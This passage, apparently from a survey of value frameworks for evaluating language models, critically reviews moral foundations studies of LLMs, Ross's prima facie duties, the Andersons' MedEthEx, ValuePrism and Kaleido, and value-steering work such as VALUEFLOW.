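Researchers developed the MFQ-2 with data from 25 populations and report that it is reliable across cultures and predicts other attitudes better than its predecessor. This is a good answer to the complaint about measurement. The revision also supports part of the complaint about the list, because the old fairness score had combined two separate concerns. The main cross-cultural study had 3,902 participants in 19 populations, or about 205 in each. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' caution that these people "were educated enough to complete the surveys online".

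Separating equality from proportionality matters for interpreting a model's fairness score. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives put particular weight on equality, whereas people on both sides of politics value proportionality. A middling score for fairness could therefore come from a model that favours equal incomes and dislikes merit pay, or from one with the opposite views.

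### Models compared with Americans

Abdulhai and colleagues did early work on the moral foundations of language models in 2023. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding that larger models matched human moral and political values more closely.

Kirgis (2025) found the reverse in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*. He gave 116 of the vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The models rated each behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). He put each vignette in a separate query so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. He used the ratings that Clifford and colleagues had collected from a representative sample of Americans as the human baseline.

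For each developer and foundation, Kirgis calculated the average difference

Δ = (1/n) Σ (s_q − h_q)

where s_q is the model's rating of vignette *q*, h_q is the average human rating, and n is the number of vignette ratings included. In an invented example with two loyalty vignettes, people give averages of 2.5 and 3.0 and a model gives 1.5 and 2.6. The differences are −1.0 and −0.4, so Δ is −0.7, and the model is more lenient about disloyalty than people are. Positive and negative differences can cancel, so a value near zero doesn't guarantee that the model agrees with people about individual cases.

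On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the trend may not have continued in later models.

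Kirgis describes the pattern as a liberal slant, which fits what psychologists have found about American voters. He also raises another possible explanation for the low loyalty ratings. Loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers train models to be honest. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year is telling the truth, so a model that excuses him may give little weight to loyalty or a great deal to honesty. Because honesty isn't on the list, researchers can't tell the two apart from the scores.

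The scoring method also differed between models. For most, Kirgis averaged ten answers per vignette. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, he multiplied each of the three most probable ratings by its probability and added the results, without dividing by the total probability of the three. If the three ratings account for only 95% of the probability, the score comes out 5% too low. The effect is probably small, but it lowers scores for some developers and not others.

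Kirgis also checked whether the foundations correlate across models as they do across people. In the original theory, care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. Models that rated disloyalty severely also tended to rate violations of authority and sanctity severely. But care was not strongly correlated with fairness, and was instead correlated with authority and sanctity. Kirgis interprets the results as some support for the test's construct validity when applied to models. The support is limited because the 21 models come from six developers and are not independent cases, since one developer's training choices can affect several models.

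### Models answering as people from 19 countries

An American baseline can't show whether models represent other cultures. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. He instructed each model to answer as a person from each of 19 countries, sampled it 50 times per country, and compared the results with human data from Atari and colleagues. He concluded that models flatten moral differences between cultures and represent Western views better than others.

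Münker lists the six dimensions of the MFQ-2 as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, but the questionnaire has equality and proportionality in place of fairness, and no liberty scale. His appendix reproduces the correct 36 items and his results table uses equality and proportionality, so he seems to have misdescribed the test rather than used the wrong one. The scores may still be sound, but the study provides no evidence about how models treat liberty, and its "fairness" is not comparable with the single fairness score of older studies.

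Münker reports the mean absolute difference between human and model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where the largest possible difference is 4. Seven of the 114 values in his table are higher than that, including 4.79 for Mistral 7B answering as an Egyptian. Either he calculated something other than what he describes or the figures contain mistakes.

Even taken at face value, these distances don't show that models represent Western countries better. Averaged over the six models, South Africa was the closest match (1.235), and the five African countries were closer on average than the five European ones (1.42 against 1.57). Japan was by far the furthest, at 2.97. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger Mistral model was closer to people than the smaller one, but the smaller Qwen and Llama models were closer than the larger ones.

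Münker ran a separate statistical test on each item for each model to see whether the assigned country changed the answers. In his table, 143 of the 202 tests that produced a result were significant at the usual 5% level, although he writes that most were not. Every model except Mistral 7B showed significant differences on most items, so the models usually changed their answers with the country. They may have changed them too little or in the wrong direction, which the comparison with human answers could show if its distances were reliable. His broader warning against replacing survey respondents with models is sensible, but this study supports it less strongly than its conclusion suggests.

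### Objections to the list itself

These profiles would be less useful if the foundations were the wrong categories. In 2011 the philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued that the number of foundations looked contrived and that the theory ignored equally good candidates. They also doubted that its account of innate mental modules was consistent with neuroscience. Graham and colleagues answer that "innate" does not mean fixed or insensitive to the environment, and that one can accept the theory without believing in modules. They concede that the list of foundations is provisional and offer the five criteria for judging new candidates.

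The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has proposed a different list in his theory of morality as cooperation. He argues that moral rules solve problems of living together and come in seven kinds: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting others' property. His list includes bravery, property and duties to family, which are not separate categories among the five foundations, and omits sanctity because avoiding disease is not a form of cooperation.

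A defender of moral foundations theory could add the missing items if they met the criteria. The main disagreement is over sanctity. Curry starts from an account of what morality is for, and so has a principled reason to leave things out, while Graham and colleagues start from what people condemn. Atari and colleagues recall research among Brahmins in India, who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. If the aim is to describe human moral judgment, the description should include that belief whether or not it helps anyone cooperate.

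Kurt Gray and his colleagues object, more radically, that moral judgment rests on a single concern, harm. In their theory, people condemn seemingly harmless acts because they perceive a victim. The Brahmins, for instance, might think that the son's haircut injures his dead father. Loyalty, authority and sanctity would then be names for different ways people think harm comes about.

Graham and colleagues reply that a single principle is more elegant but describes morality less completely. Calling every moral concern a perception of harm does not explain why some people perceive harm in a haircut and others don't. Explaining that requires finer categories, but Gray can accept these as kinds of harm. The dispute is about whether people condemn acts in which they perceive no harm at all, which is hard to settle with a questionnaire if "harm" covers anything a respondent believes to be damaging.

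The two theories are not equally useful for testing models. If Gray is right, a profile of five scores can still be informative, just as a crime survey can usefully separate burglary from fraud, but it would not show that the model has five basic values.

### Foundations in a model's internal activations

Yu and colleagues think evidence from inside language models is relevant to this dispute. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long row of numbers, called activations. They looked in the activations of 14 open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for directions that correspond to the five foundations. Half were base models, trained only on large amounts of text, and half were versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions.

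They expanded the vignettes to about 200 for each foundation and for social conventions, using a language model to write new ones and people to check them. At each layer they calculated

v = mean activation for set A − mean activation for set B

where set A holds, say, the care vignettes and set B holds the comparison vignettes. They then scaled v to a length of 1. The activation for any new text can be projected onto v, which gives a single score for how far it lies in the direction of care.

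Next they tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about a given foundation tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than posts in the comparison group. The directions therefore arise from learning to predict text, before any training on how to behave. The effect of later training varied by model. For example, it made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B.

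The separation was modest, although Yu and colleagues call the directions "highly separable". A typical base model scored a randomly chosen authority post above a randomly chosen comparison post about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Authority was the clearest foundation; for loyalty, the least clear, the figure was 56%. These figures somewhat overstate the separation because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

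The foundations grouped differently in the models than in the theory. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the original theory pairs it with care. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models, whereas the theory groups it with loyalty and authority. Yu and colleagues suggest that training brings fairness, loyalty and authority closer together by rewarding compliance. They warn that these comparisons do not directly test the theory as an account of human morality.

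Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues are less cautious and claim "computational support" for pluralism over theories based on harm. Their results do not support this. They built one direction for each foundation from examples they had already sorted into five groups, so they could not have found that morality has a different number of parts. Being able to tell two things apart also does not show that neither reduces to something more basic. A model could presumably distinguish descriptions of burglary from descriptions of fraud, and Gray would say that both are harms.

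Their evidence that the directions affect behaviour is stronger. While a model answered the MFQ-2, they added a multiple of a foundation's direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength and sign of the change. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the target foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to α. This test averaged equality and proportionality back into a single fairness score, which discards the distinction the MFQ-2 was designed to make.

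They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower features. Some of Llama's features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Steering with ten such features usually moved the scores more than steering with the whole direction. The labels on individual features are less convincing. GPT-5.1 wrote them and human experts checked them, but one feature listed under authority responds to mentions of assistants, as in "assistant professor".

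A model that had simply become more inclined to agree with statements would also score higher on a questionnaire. In a further experiment that helps to rule this out, Yu and colleagues pushed each model from authority toward care and gave it Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire, centring the scores to cancel out any general tendency to agree. They predicted that universalism and benevolence would rise and that tradition and conformity would fall. Universalism, benevolence and tradition each moved as predicted in 11 of the 14 models, and conformity did in 10. Centring means that some scores must fall when others rise, but it doesn't determine that tradition and conformity will be the ones to fall.

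When the models rated their own political views from very liberal to very conservative, only four of the 14 moved in the liberal direction that the theory predicts. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in a single question and to training that discourages models from taking political positions. Researchers should be careful about inferring a model's politics from its moral foundations, since the link that psychologists found in American voters did not reliably appear in these models.

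## Ross's duties and generated lists of values, rights and duties

Unlike Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, which came out of research on what people care about, Ross's list of duties came out of a dispute about what people ought to do. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argues against G. E. Moore's theory that an act is right when it produces more good than any other act open to the agent. In the chapter that contains the list, "What Makes Right Acts Right?", he relies mainly on the example of promises.

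### The argument from promises

A person who keeps a promise because he thinks he ought to is usually thinking of the promise he made, not of the good that will follow. But Ross says that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment if he could help the victims of an accident instead. His reason is that there is also a duty to relieve distress, which in these circumstances is "more of a duty" than keeping the promise, whereas Moore would say that helping does more good.

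Both explanations imply the same conclusion about the accident, so Ross looks for a case where they differ. In his example, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while another act would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing. The two acts have equally good consequences otherwise. Moore's theory implies that the promise should be broken, but Ross thinks that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it.

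A utilitarian can reply that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking one weakens it. If the gain in trust is x and the loss is y, keeping the promise produces 1,000 + x and breaking it produces 1,001 − y, so keeping it produces more good whenever x + y is more than 1. Ross answers by increasing B's benefit to 1,000 + x + y + z. Breaking the promise then produces 1,000 + x + z after the loss of trust, which exceeds the total for keeping it by z, however small z is. The utilitarian now has to recommend breaking it, and Ross doubts that anyone really thinks about promises like this. He adds the case of two men dying alone together, where a broken promise could not affect anyone else's trust.

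The argument depends on the reader agreeing with Ross about these cases. He concedes that he can't prove that a promise creates a moral claim, and can only ask doubters to think again. Still, the argument explains why his list includes three duties, out of seven, that arise from things particular people have already done, which an estimate of future benefits would leave out.

| Duty | What gives rise to it |
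|---|---|
| Fidelity | One's own promises, including implicit ones |
| Reparation | A wrong one has done |
| Gratitude | Services that others have done for one |
| Justice | A distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit |
| Beneficence | The chance to improve other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure |
| Self-improvement | The chance to improve one's own virtue or intelligence |
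| Non-maleficence | The possibility of injuring others |

Ross warns that some of these names are loose. "Gratitude" normally refers to a motive, but he thinks our duty is to do certain things, whatever our motives. He chose "beneficence" over "benevolence" for the same reason. Schwartz's benevolence, by contrast, is a goal that motivates a person. Ross's focus on actions helps anyone who labels a language model's answers, because an answer can benefit its reader whether or not the model has motives.

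Many familiar duties are missing from the list because Ross regards them as combinations of the duties on it. The duty to obey the law, for instance, comes partly from gratitude for what one's country has provided, partly from an implicit promise one makes by living there, and partly from the good that laws do. Ross answers the complaint that the list follows no logical principle by saying that it records what we find when we reflect on our convictions. He would welcome a better classification, but not one that is simpler only because it ignores some of those convictions.

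### Prima facie duty and duty proper

A prima facie duty rests on a single feature of an act, such as the fact that it keeps a promise. Whether the act is a person's duty proper depends on all its morally significant features, including whom it would harm.

Ross apologises for the term "prima facie duty" because it can mislead in two ways. It sounds like a special type of duty, but a prima facie duty may turn out not to be one's duty at all. It also suggests a first impression that could prove false, but Ross means a real feature of the situation. He compares it to gravitation. A body tends to move toward each body that attracts it, and each tendency is real, although the body's actual movement depends on all the forces together.

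Ross defines the right act as the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. This resembles the way a physicist adds forces to calculate an object's actual movement, but Ross denies that there are general rules for estimating how much each duty counts. The computational projects that resemble his theory keep the idea of a balance and add such rules.

Ross says some duties tend to be more binding than others. Keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services all carry a good deal of weight, and non-maleficence is more binding than beneficence, since we shouldn't in general kill one person to keep another alive. These tendencies are not a fixed ranking. Fidelity normally comes before beneficence, but a person should break a trivial promise to help the victims of an accident. To find out what to do, a person has to study the situation as fully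 as possible and then form an opinion about which duty is most pressing.

Ross thinks that the general principles of duty are self-evident to a mature person who reflects on them, much like the axioms of mathematics. He thinks verdicts about particular acts are only more or less probable, partly because nobody can foresee all the effects of an act, so a person who acts on one takes "a moral risk".

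### The seven duties applied to a lie

Suppose a friend has just given a dull speech at her sister's wedding and asks you how it went. Ross's duty of fidelity counts against telling her a comforting lie. Ross also says that when we tell the truth, we think our duty is to produce a true view in the other person's mind. Saying "I've never heard a speech like it" would then seem to breach the duty too, if you mean her to take it as praise.

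Beneficence supports the lie but may also oppose it, since Ross counts understanding as a good, and an honest answer could help her with her next speech. It also matters whether a blunt answer would injure her or merely fail to cheer her up, because non-maleficence is a more binding duty than beneficence.

The example leaves out facts that determine whether the other duties apply. If the speaker insulted her, he owes her reparation. If she nursed him through an illness, he owes her gratitude. It isn't obvious that a lie is a good way to fulfil either duty. Self-improvement counts against the lie if he is trying to break a habit of dishonesty. Justice has no clear bearing unless the praise would deprive a better speaker of some credit.

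If the truth would only mildly disappoint the friend, Ross's remark that fidelity normally comes first suggests telling it. If the friend were dying and had little else to be happy about, the lie might be right. Ross's list of seven duties is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on a judgement about the details.

Ross's list is difficult to use for labelling a model's answers because fidelity, reparation and gratitude depend on the history between the people involved, which a one-line question rarely includes. A model's answers may never mention gratitude because nothing in the questions suggests that anyone has done anyone else a favour.

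### Rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to build programs that reason about ethics well before modern language models. They began with utilitarianism, which is easier to program. Users of their program JEREMY entered how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers for each person, added the results, and recommended the action with the highest total.

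Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, rejected this theory because it could justify killing one person to save five. They preferred Ross's seven duties but objected that he gives no procedure for settling conflicts between them. People who have only intuition to guide them can rationalise whatever they feel like doing by calling the convenient duty the most important. Ross can reply that a judgement may be fallible without being arbitrary, but his theory makes bad faith hard to detect.

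They also claimed that the theory is inconsistent, because one duty could imply that an act is right while another implies that it is wrong. They overlooked the distinction between prima facie duty and duty proper. Breaking a promise in order to help an accident victim is prima facie wrong in one respect and prima facie right in another, which is not a contradiction.

Their solution was to learn a decision rule from cases on which ethicists agree. An ethicist describes the possible actions, says which is correct, and scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). A program then looks for a rule that gives the right answer in every case so far. The ethicist tests the rule on further cases and corrects any mistakes.

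MedEthEx, the prototype, handled a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die without it. The ethicists judged that the worker should accept his decision because it is fully autonomous.

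On the scales for respecting autonomy and avoiding harm, the two actions score as follows.

| Action | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Try again | −1 | +2 | +1 |

Adding the scores gives the wrong answer. A greater weight for autonomy would correct it here, but Anderson and colleagues thought fixed weights were too simple to capture how duties relate in general. They used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for if-then rules to fit a set of true and false examples. An invented example of such a rule is "accept the refusal if doing so scores at least 3 points higher on autonomy". This rule applies to the religious patient, because +2 is 3 points above −1. It doesn't apply if the worker doubts that the decision is fully autonomous, because accepting then scores only +1. The choice would then depend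 on the other duties.

The dilemma had 18 possible cases. MedEthEx learned a rule from four of them, plus the same four with the actions reversed as negative examples, and the rule covered the rest. Anderson and colleagues regard this as support for their approach, and it does suggest that expert verdicts on one narrow question follow a pattern that a short rule can express. But the correct answers came from the published views of two bioethicists and from the project's own ethicist, so the result does not show whether other experts would accept the rule. Much of the moral judgement also happens before the program starts, such as when someone decides whether a dying man's refusal is fully autonomous.

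### Where the Andersons depart from Ross

Anderson et al. explain in *MedEthEx* that the program implements Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* rather than Ross's list. Beauchamp and Childress recognise four duties, which are beneficence, non-maleficence, justice and respect for autonomy. Ross has no separate duty to respect autonomy, and the four principles do not include fidelity, reparation or gratitude, the duties he relied on most against Moore. Anderson and colleagues chose the shorter list partly because four duties are easier to manage than seven. The dilemma about refusing treatment involved every duty on the shorter list except justice.

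The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) distinguishes two of the Andersons' programs, MedEthEx and EthEl, from a third that follows Ross's theory. EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medication. All three share the structure of his theory, in which several duties can conflict and none always wins. Only the third can be called an application of the theory, and even there a learned rule decides which duty wins, a decision Ross left to judgement.

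The method resembles Ross's account of moral learning in one way, since he too thinks we reach general principles through particular cases. We see that keeping one promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another is, until we grasp that keeping any promise is. This teaches us that having promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it, but Ross doesn't think we can learn a principle for when it counts enough. He could accept a rule like MedEthEx's as a summary of past verdicts, but not as a reason to stop examining the next case.

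In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson describe a later, more general system that expresses an ethical principle through duties to minimise or maximise certain features of actions. This suits harm and benefit, which come in degrees, better than it suits promises. According to Ross, someone who has promised to return a friend's book does his duty only if the friend receives it. If he packs the book carelessly and it arrives, he has kept his promise. If he packs it carefully and the post office loses it, he must send another copy. It is hard to say what a score of +1 for fidelity would mean here.

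Programmers have continued to use Beauchamp and Childress's principles. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later health care program that represents the principles and the facts of a case, such as whether the patient is an adult, as points in a network. The links between points are weighted, so some facts influence the result more than others. This method is closer to a weighted sum than to the if-then rules that Anderson and colleagues preferred.

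Language model researchers appear to have used Ross's own list directly much less than Schwartz's values or the moral foundations, probably because he left no questionnaire or scoring instructions. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) takes its title from a coarser division, between judging acts by their results and judging them by duties. Ross's theory is hard to place in a test built on that division because it is deontological but counts beneficence as a duty, and it holds that we ought to do whatever produces the most good when no special obligation applies. A model that cites consequences in one answer and a promise in the next could be reasoning as Ross recommends in both.

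### ValuePrism's 218,000 entries

In 2023, Sorensen and colleagues, unlike the Andersons, let a language model name the considerations. Their dataset, ValuePrism, contains about 31,000 short descriptions of situations. They selected these from 1.3 million that members of the public had typed into a demonstration of Delphi, an earlier model that gives moral judgements. They removed entries unrelated to morality and reduced the share of sexual and offensive material.

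The situations reflect what people like to try in such a demonstration. In the largest cluster, 732 situations are about stealing bread because of hunger. Another 68 are about killing a bear, and 62 are about lying to friends to protect their feelings or the friendship.

For each situation, GPT-4 wrote the values, rights and duties that might be relevant, including ones that oppose each other. It added a short explanation to each one and labeled each one as supporting the action, opposing it, or able to do either. The whole dataset cost $1,043.80 to generate.

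| Type | Entries | Distinct labels | Average per situation | Average uses per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 | 23 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 | 11 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 | 6 |

The vocabulary is open because GPT-4 could write any label, but the three types were fixed in advance. The prompt defined values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as claims that people have against others or society, and duties as obligations that hold whether or not we want to fulfil them. When Sorensen and colleagues later asked people what was missing, one replied "do what is correct", which the researchers acknowledge has no natural place in their framework.

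The number of distinct labels overstates the number of distinct considerations. "Duty of honesty", "duty to be honest", "duty to be truthful" and "duty to tell the truth" count as four labels, although Ross would put them all under fidelity. An open vocabulary can separate honesty from kindness, which Schwartz's ten types cannot do, but researchers comparing two models then have to decide which labels mean the same thing.

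Sorensen and colleagues do not cite Ross. They refer to an encyclopedia entry on deontological ethics for their concept of duty, and they describe duties as weighty reasons that competing concerns do not easily override. This implies that competing concerns sometimes override them, so the concept is close to Ross's prima facie duty. Some of Ross's vocabulary also appears in the data without his name. GPT-4 listed two such duties for the situation "supporting a drug addict". The duty of beneficence favours giving support, while the duty of non-maleficence could count either way because the support might enable the addiction.

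### How people rated the entries

Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the dataset, with three people rating each entry. All three rated 91% of the entries as good and accepted 87% of the labels for support or opposition. They suggested a missing value, right or duty 0.35% of the time.

The standard for a good entry was lenient, since raters had to judge only whether someone could reasonably think it, even if they disagreed. In a second study, Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people from varied backgrounds in the United States whether they themselves agreed with the entries. They agreed 81% of the time. One of the least popular entries was a duty of gratitude to tip one's landlord, which 8% accepted.

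The same participants reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, compared with 0.35% in the first study. Some of the gap comes from how the questions were asked, since crowdworkers in the first study could tick an optional box after rating a long list, while the second survey asked everyone directly. Many people in the second survey also wrote only "yes", without naming what was missing. The true rate of omission is therefore uncertain, but the 0.35% figure mainly measures how rarely people volunteered an addition.

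### Kaleido's lists and relevance scores

Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, in five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Kaleido writes possible values, rights and duties for a new situation, scores their relevance and valence, and explains them. To produce a list, the full system generates 100 candidates, removes those with low relevance scores, and then removes near-duplicates.

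People compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. They preferred the largest Kaleido model's lists 58.3% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter version's 55.5% of the time. It is surprising that a student model outperformed its teacher, and length may explain part of the result. Kaleido's lists averaged about eight entries, and GPT-4's had seven. When Sorensen and colleagues adjusted the 3-billion-parameter version to give about 11 entries, its win rate rose to 58.0%, and when they reduced the number to five, the rate fell to 39.0%.

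List length cannot be the whole explanation, however. The smallest Kaleido gave 8.5 entries on average and won only 32.0% of the time. Filtering for relevance also helped. Without the filter, the 3-billion-parameter system gave about 11 entries and won 51.9% of the time, less often than the longer filtered lists did.

The relevance scores are less reliable than these results suggest. In training, entries that GPT-4 had written for a situation counted as relevant to it, and entries GPT-4 had written for other situations counted as irrelevant. Kaleido thus learned to predict what GPT-4 would mention, which Sorensen and colleagues used as a substitute for what people would consider relevant. To test this substitute, they asked 18 people about each of 700 entries and compared Kaleido's score with the share who called the entry relevant. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across model sizes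 and were lowest for the largest model.

A correlation of 0.3 means that the scores account for about 9% of the variation in people's answers. The test may underestimate Kaleido somewhat, because all 700 entries came from lists that GPT-4 had written for those same situations. Most were probably relevant, and ranking relevant items is harder than separating them from irrelevant ones. But a weighted decision requires such a ranking, because if honesty and a friend's feelings both matter, the verdict depends on which matters more.

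Kaleido did better at judging whether a value, right or duty counts for or against an action. People accepted about 92% of the valence labels from the two largest versions, close to GPT-4's 93.1%. But one output in a random sample lists compassion as supporting "High-fiving someone because their dog passed away". Compassion is relevant there, but it surely counts against the high five.

### From a list to a verdict

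Kaleido can produce a decision with a formula that adds up relevance times valence for every entry, though Sorensen and colleagues did not design it mainly for that purpose. JEREMY's calculation had the same form, but used the likelihood of each person's pleasure instead of relevance and the amount of pleasure instead of valence. Anderson and colleagues abandoned utilitarianism and also decided against fixed weights for duties. Kaleido's weights are more flexible than fixed ones because it recalculates relevance when the details of a situation change, but its formula still combines the entries by addition.

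The three types create a problem for this sum, because one consideration can appear under several of them. For the situation "robbing for eating", GPT-4 wrote nine entries:

- in favour: survival, well-being, a right to food and a duty to survive;
- against: security, justice, a right to property, a duty to respect others' property and a duty to uphold the law.

If every entry had full relevance, the total would be 4 − 5 = −1, which is against the robbery. But GPT-4's explanation of justice is that robbery violates other people's property rights, so three of the five objections are about property. Counting those three as one changes the total to 4 − 3 = +1, in favour of the robbery. Survival, well-being and the duty to survive also overlap. Merging them as well changes the total back to 2 − 3 = −1, so the verdict changes twice because of how the entries are grouped.

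Kaleido's step for removing near-duplicates does not solve this, because it only compares values with values, rights with rights and duties with duties. Ross faces a similar question when he traces the duty to obey the law to three sources, but his sources are different facts: the benefits one has received, the implicit promise one has made, and the good that laws do. By contrast, the right to property and the duty to respect it describe the same fact.

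The formula worked fairly well on simple judgements. Sorensen and colleagues tested it on four collections of human moral judgements without training it on them. On the two that allowed only two answers, it was right 77.9% and 75.4% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would be right about 50% of the time. On the other two, which also allowed a neutral answer, it barely beat that baseline (64.4% against 63.1%, and 48.2% against 46.7%). Adjusting how the scores were converted into answers raised the last result to 63.0%, so much of the difficulty there came from the conversion. Delphi, which was trained to give such judgements directly, scored between 78.0% and 86.5% on the four collections.

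Sorensen and colleagues also checked whether Kaleido makes up reasons just to balance its output. They wrote ten plainly good actions and ten plainly bad ones, including genocide and neglecting one's child. Kaleido produced no reasons for the bad actions or against the good ones. The test was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and its extreme cases do not show how Kaleido treats actions that are only slightly wrong.

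The scores may be more useful for finding hard cases than for deciding them. When a situation's values support different decisions, people are more likely to disagree about it. Sorensen and colleagues measured how evenly Kaleido's predictions were split between the possible answers on 1,367 scenarios that other researchers had already classed as ambiguous or unambiguous. The predictions tended to be more evenly split on the ambiguous scenarios, although nobody had trained Kaleido to recognise ambiguity. A developer could use this result to decide when a model should lay out the competing considerations and leave the choice to the user.

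## Steering a model's answers with a list of values

A tool like Kaleido can flag a question on which values conflict, but someone still has to decide how the model should answer it. Developers usually train a model toward the answers that people prefer on average, which can hide disagreement among those people. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment look for ways to make a model serve people with different values. A list helps because a developer can pick a value from it and steer the model toward an answer it would not otherwise give.

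### Three targets for plural answers

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for this research, define three targets:

- Overton pluralism: the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, or one answer that combines them.
- Steerable pluralism: the model's answer faithfully reflects a perspective that someone has chosen, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought.
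- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population do.

Suppose 70% of a population would allow assisted dying and 30% would forbid it. A model that meets the first target presents both positions, one that meets the second argues for whichever position the user requests, and one that meets the third supports assisted dying in about 70% of its answers.

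Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each target has a weakness. Presenting every reasonable view can create false balance if the developer misjudges which views are reasonable. Steering toward a broad perspective can stereotype the people who hold it. Matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and somebody has to choose the population. None of the three targets requires a list of values, but researchers have used lists to pursue all of them.

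### How VALUEFLOW scores and steers an answer

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, set out to control how strongly an answer expresses a value, which they call its intensity. Given a request *x* and several values, each with a target intensity λ, they call a model steerable if its answer *y* satisfies

I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ for every value aᵢ

where I is the measured intensity. The definition is only as good as the measurement, and the common practice of asking a language model for a rating turned out to be unreliable. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed on 48% of them about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Models agree more often about which of two texts expresses a value more strongly. Scores built from such comparisons cut the disagreement to 29%, which is better but still high.

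The method starts from four lists: Schwartz's refined values, six moral foundations (the original five plus liberty), Ross's seven duties, and a classification of human rights. Kim and colleagues arranged every list except the duties as a hierarchy, using Schwartz's own groups and subdivisions for his values. Seven language models sorted existing texts by voting at each level. A category won if at least five models chose it or it led by two votes. Otherwise the models voted again with "neutral" as an option, and people decided the remaining cases.

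The texts for duties came from ValuePrism, so this sorting put its thousands of freely written duty labels under Ross's seven headings. The hierarchy also puts trustworthiness under fairness, which makes it clear where to classify a lie. The moral foundations leave that open.

Kim and colleagues used the sorted texts to train an embedding model, which converts a text into a row of numbers. Texts with the same place in a hierarchy and the same attitude to the value receive similar rows. To connect the four lists, they added 274 reference sentences describing situations that come up under several of the lists, such as "Telling a lie to protect someone's emotions."

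They then built a database of intensity scores from about 10,000 texts per value. Language models compared the texts, mostly in pairs, and a statistical model turned the results into a score θ for each text. For two texts *i* and *j*, the probability that *i* ranks higher is

P(i above j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

If two texts' scores differ by 1, the stronger text wins the comparison about 73% of the time. The final scores run from −10 to 10. Kim and colleagues warn that a 6 for security and a 6 for hedonism don't represent equal strength, because they calculated the scores separately for each value.

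To score a new answer, a judge model ranks it alongside five texts from the database, and repeats this three times with different texts. For example, a user might ask whether to leave a dull but permanent job for a post at a start-up.

With a strong target for security, the model's advice is that she should stay until the company can show it has a year's funding, because her rent depends on regular pay. With a strong target for stimulation, its advice is that she should go, because the boredom won't improve and she can look for another job if the company fails. Suppose the judge compares the first answer with texts that score −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 for security, and always places it between the top two, which gives it a score of about 6. If the model's ordinary answer scores 2, steering has raised the intensity of security by about 4.

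### What ten models did when steered

Kim and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 500 prompts and 32 values. They mainly instructed the models to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value. They also tried giving the models three sample texts of the target intensity instead, which produced less extreme answers.

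Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted furthest in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted least, and barely moved on benevolence or universalism even when prompted to reject them strongly. By that definition, this is poor steerability, but a developer may want a model that refuses to argue against caring about others. The roadmap recommends steering only within an acceptable range, which allows for such refusals.

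The values also responded differently to steering. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Steering increased hedonism more easily than it reduced it. Security mostly fell, because the models' ordinary answers already expressed a good deal of it.

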